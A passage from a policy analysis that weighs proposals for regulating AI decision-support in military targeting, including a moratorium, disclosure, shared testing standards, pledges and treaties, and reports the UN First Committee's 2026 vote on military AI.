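Verification is the proposal's greatest weakness. No instrument can detect whether a targeting officer opened an AI-generated list, whereas seismographs can pick up an underground nuclear test from another continent. The same platform may also handle logistics, intelligence and targeting, so a force could keep it running and claim that its officers no longer used it to choose targets. An inspector would need the system's logs and the strike files, and armed forces guard both closely.

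Part of the case for the moratorium is that it would shift the burden of proof. At present, a campaigner who thinks a system is unsafe must show this without access to it. During a moratorium, the armed force would have to show that the system is safe before using it again. That seems fair to the civilians whom a mistake would harm. A commander could reply that delay also harms civilians if the software would have found the note about a playground that a tired analyst missed. The strength of that reply depends on error rates that the armed forces have mostly not published, which supports at least the campaigners' demand for openness.

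More than 300 organisations belong to Stop Killer Robots, but Klare names no state that backed a ban on AI in targeting. A country at war would find a moratorium particularly hard to accept unless its enemy also stopped, and neither could check whether the other had.

### Openness and shared testing

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots also want states to disclose immediately what role AI plays in their use of force and how it affects civilians. Privacy International adds that states should not use "national security" as a blanket excuse to avoid regulation. The disclosure proposal is broad enough to cover every AI-DSS, but its value depends on what states would have to publish, because an army could announce that it uses AI "to support human decisions" without revealing anything useful.

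The approval rate does not show how many mistakes reviewers catch. It would be more useful to publish the number of nominations per reviewer, the usual time spent on each, and the results of later investigations into a random sample of approved targets. An enemy could not learn from these figures which signals the software looks for, so secrecy is a weak reason to withhold them. A government might have more reason to worry about what its own voters would think of them.

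Armed forces already disclose some information when it suits them. According to Human Rights Watch, Pentagon figures show a surge in the use of Maven around the time of the Iran campaign, and officials readily credited AI with the campaign's tempo. Yet the Pentagon intended to withhold its report on the Minab school for months. A duty to publish would help most with information that armed forces would rather not release. Outsiders could check some of what a state published against leaks, satellite images and testimony, as journalists did with Israeli statements about Lavender, but they could not easily detect omissions.

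Openness also matters to victims. Human Rights Watch asks states for accessible ways to obtain a remedy, but a family that does not know software helped select its house cannot ask whether anyone checked the result.

It also recommends a process for developing common good practice on TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), legal reviews, audits and reviews after an attack. Human Rights Watch says that forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, so in practice they are testing it on the battlefield. It argues that withdrawing a bad system afterwards does not solve the problem, because a force that cannot anticipate a system's effects lacks the information the law requires before an attack.

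How much testing is enough is partly a matter of arithmetic. If the software makes no mistakes on 300 known cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. (A common rule of thumb for this upper limit, at 95% confidence, is to divide three by the number of faultless cases.) In a campaign with 10,000 nominations, a 1% error rate would mean about 100 wrong ones. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, testers would need roughly 3,000 faultless cases. If developers then retrained the model, testers would, strictly speaking, have to start the count again.

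Rare but important cases are the hardest to test. There may be few images of schools that used to belong to a military compound, and testers could learn very little about a case like Minab from a set with only one or two of them. States could pool their cases, but Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may not be suitable for testing a system that another force will use elsewhere. States could more easily share methods. A common standard might require testers to include protected places and outdated records, to repeat the tests in unfamiliar terrain, and to measure how many errors the reviewer catches as well as how many the software makes.

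Shared practice of this kind probably has the best prospects of the more substantial proposals. The UN office had invited states to describe their tests at Geneva, and Spain, Switzerland and others had already put specific measures in their submissions. No government would have to concede that its past strikes were wrong. Verification would still be limited, but a parliament or an auditor could at least compare an armed force with a published standard. The risk is that states agree on how to test the software but leave out the officers, because testing them is harder and more embarrassing.

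An exchange of information would require even less of states. They could warn one another about faults, much as airlines share reports of near misses, and this could save lives if several of them use the same supplier's model. But armed forces have much stronger reasons than airlines to hide their failures. The exchange would also be much less useful without the United States, which has more operational experience with these systems than almost any other country.

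### A pledge or a treaty

One non-binding idea at Geneva was a voluntary pledge to exclude AI from decisions involved in killing people. Taken literally, this would go as far as the moratorium, because an AI-DSS that ranks a list or summarises a folder is involved in the decision. Governments that signed it would probably read it more narrowly, as a promise that a human makes the final choice. Pentagon policy and the IDF's published rules already require that, so a state could sign on those terms without changing anything.

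A binding ban on AI in targeting would have clearer legal effect for states that joined it. Their soldiers would receive orders based on it, their courts might apply it, and their companies would know what they could sell. But the states that already use these systems in war are the least likely to join. For decision support, a ban would also leave the same doubt about where an AI's contribution begins.

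Human Rights Watch suggests a more limited legal step: discussing how the duty to take precautions applies to military AI. Like Dorsey, it rejects time pressure as an excuse for poor checks when the attacker created that pressure. States could adopt a sentence saying so in an Assembly resolution by majority vote, and their lawyers could copy it into military manuals. The sentence would not be binding, but it would make the excuse harder to use.

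Some supporters of the UN process might hesitate even over that. Human Rights Watch cites Project ASGARD, a prototype targeting system that British forces tried out in Estonia in 2025. Its promoters said it could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes and double the army's lethality. The United Kingdom was one of the original sponsors of the 2024 resolution, so a state can support UN talks while trying to speed up its own targeting.

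The table applies the proposals to two cases from the earlier sections. It assumes that the state concerned had accepted each proposal and followed it in good faith.

| Proposal | Strikes on junior militants in Gaza, as officers described them | The school at Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting | Would have ruled out attacks based on a Lavender score | The outdated database entry would have remained, but staff could not have counted on Maven to catch it |
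| Publication of review times and investigated errors | Outsiders could have learned of the 20-second checks from the army itself | No effect on the strike, but the inquiry's findings would be public |
| Shared testing standard that includes users | Testers would have measured how many wrong names a 20-second check lets through | A test with outdated entries could have shown that Maven did not flag them |
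| Pledge that a human makes the final decision | Already met on paper | Already met on paper |
| Treaty limited to autonomous weapons | Not covered | Not covered |

Good faith is a large assumption, but shared testing, one of the less ambitious proposals, might have been among the most useful in the case of Minab.

### The vote of October 2026

When the First Committee returned to the subject in the autumn, positions had changed little. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted on human control. Pakistan pointed out that armed forces already use AI to identify targets. The United States said that the UN was not the right place to debate superintelligence in the military domain. A system can mark a house on a map or put a name near the top of a list without superintelligence,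 so the US description leaves out most of the subject.

On 30 October 2026 the committee adopted the third resolution by the Netherlands and South Korea. Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, an article on the South Korean government's website, puts the number of states in favour at 171. That is eight more than in the committee's 2025 vote. The extra votes could all have come from the 20 of the UN's 193 members that did not take part in 2025, so the increase does not necessarily mean that any opponent changed its mind.

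The new text provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. Each resolution has asked a little more of the UN than the one before: first a report, then a three-day meeting, and now a dialogue. The word "structured" suggests a planned series of discussions, perhaps with fixed topics, though these would not be negotiations. Whether the dialogue produces results will depend on its mandate and procedures.

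Whatever Russia's motives, its complaints about the Geneva meeting are a fairly good guide to what states need to know about any dialogue: who sets the topics, what part researchers and campaigners may play, and who approves the final report. If approval requires consensus, one government can remove every sentence it dislikes. A summary written on the chair's personal authority can be franker, but governments can ignore it more easily. For AI-DSS, the choice of topics may matter most, because a dialogue that covers logistics, cyber operations, nuclear command and autonomous systems in a few days would again leave only an hour or two for target nomination.

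States will also disagree over the word "responsible" in the dialogue's subject. Even Mexico, which voted for the 2025 resolution, argued that states had never agreed on what the word means.

Nguyen calls the resolution the first and only one of its kind at the UN, which is true if that means a resolution on military AI as a whole. In December 2025 the Assembly also adopted a resolution on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. Mexico proposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will. The Assembly has adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons as well.

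In that resolution, as the United Nations quotes it, the Assembly demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. This demand is stronger and more specific than anything the Assembly had said about conventional targeting by the end of 2025, but it also lost votes. France and the United Kingdom, which supported the broader resolution, opposed the nuclear one, as did the United States and Russia. A text on AI-DSS with a comparable demand, such as requiring a person to check every nominated target against separate evidence, might similarly lose support among the states that use these systems.

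The full Assembly has the final vote on the First Committee's texts and normally takes them together. On 3 December 2026 it adopted one of them, China's resolution on cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology, according to *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (万 and 曹, 2026). The Assembly therefore probably voted on the military AI resolution at about the same time. Since 171 states had voted for that resolution in committee, its adoption would have been almost certain.

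### Autonomous weapons and UNIDIR's forum

The older talks on autonomous weapons have not overtaken this process. Stop Killer Robots reports in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* that a large majority in the Assembly again backed a resolution on the subject in 2026. In November, however, the parties to the CCW extended their discussions to 2028 without committing to binding rules. Privacy International and Human Rights Watch want a treaty on autonomous weapons as well as limits on decision support, and the delay affects both aims. States that cannot agree on rules for weapons that fire by themselves are unlikely to agree soon on rules for software that leaves the firing to a person. Alternatively, some of them may turn to AI-DSS because the CCW talks are stuck, which was part of the reason the sponsors of the first resolution did so.

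UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has meanwhile begun to bring in companies. In the summer of 2026 it set up a centre on AI, peace and security, and announced that the centre would include a forum on military AI, opening on 22 October, for people from "every relevant sector". ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) calls this the first international forum for the key players. That seems exaggerated, because companies, researchers and officials had met at the REAIM summits since 2023 and could all take part in the Geneva exchanges. A permanent forum would be new, but the institute's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what it would do.

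Geiss said that the centre had received money from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, two of which had voted against the Assembly's three-day meeting a year earlier. A research institute cannot adopt rules, so funding one is a safe way for governments to take part. It may also let officials from rival countries discuss technical problems without a vote at the end. The United States had said that it preferred to talk outside the UN, and ETV Bharat mentions a proposal for an American and Chinese alert system for AI incidents. UNIDIR is part of the UN, but governments may see it as somewhat separate.

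Geiss also wants to develop "practical, voluntary guidelines" for companies, arguing that their design decisions determine whether a military system is reliable and can operate within the law. Privacy International goes much further and wants companies to stop supplying AI for the use of force until rules and safeguards exist, and to disclose what personal data their military products process and on what legal basis. Few defence contractors would accept the first demand, since it would end much of their business.

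Even voluntary guidelines could deal with one problem from Minab, the confusion about whether Maven was supposed to flag old intelligence. They could ask sellers to list the errors their software does not look for and show that list to the people who approve targets, as well as the officials who sign the contract. Sellers could comply without revealing how their models work, and customers could check the list by running the software on a few outdated files.
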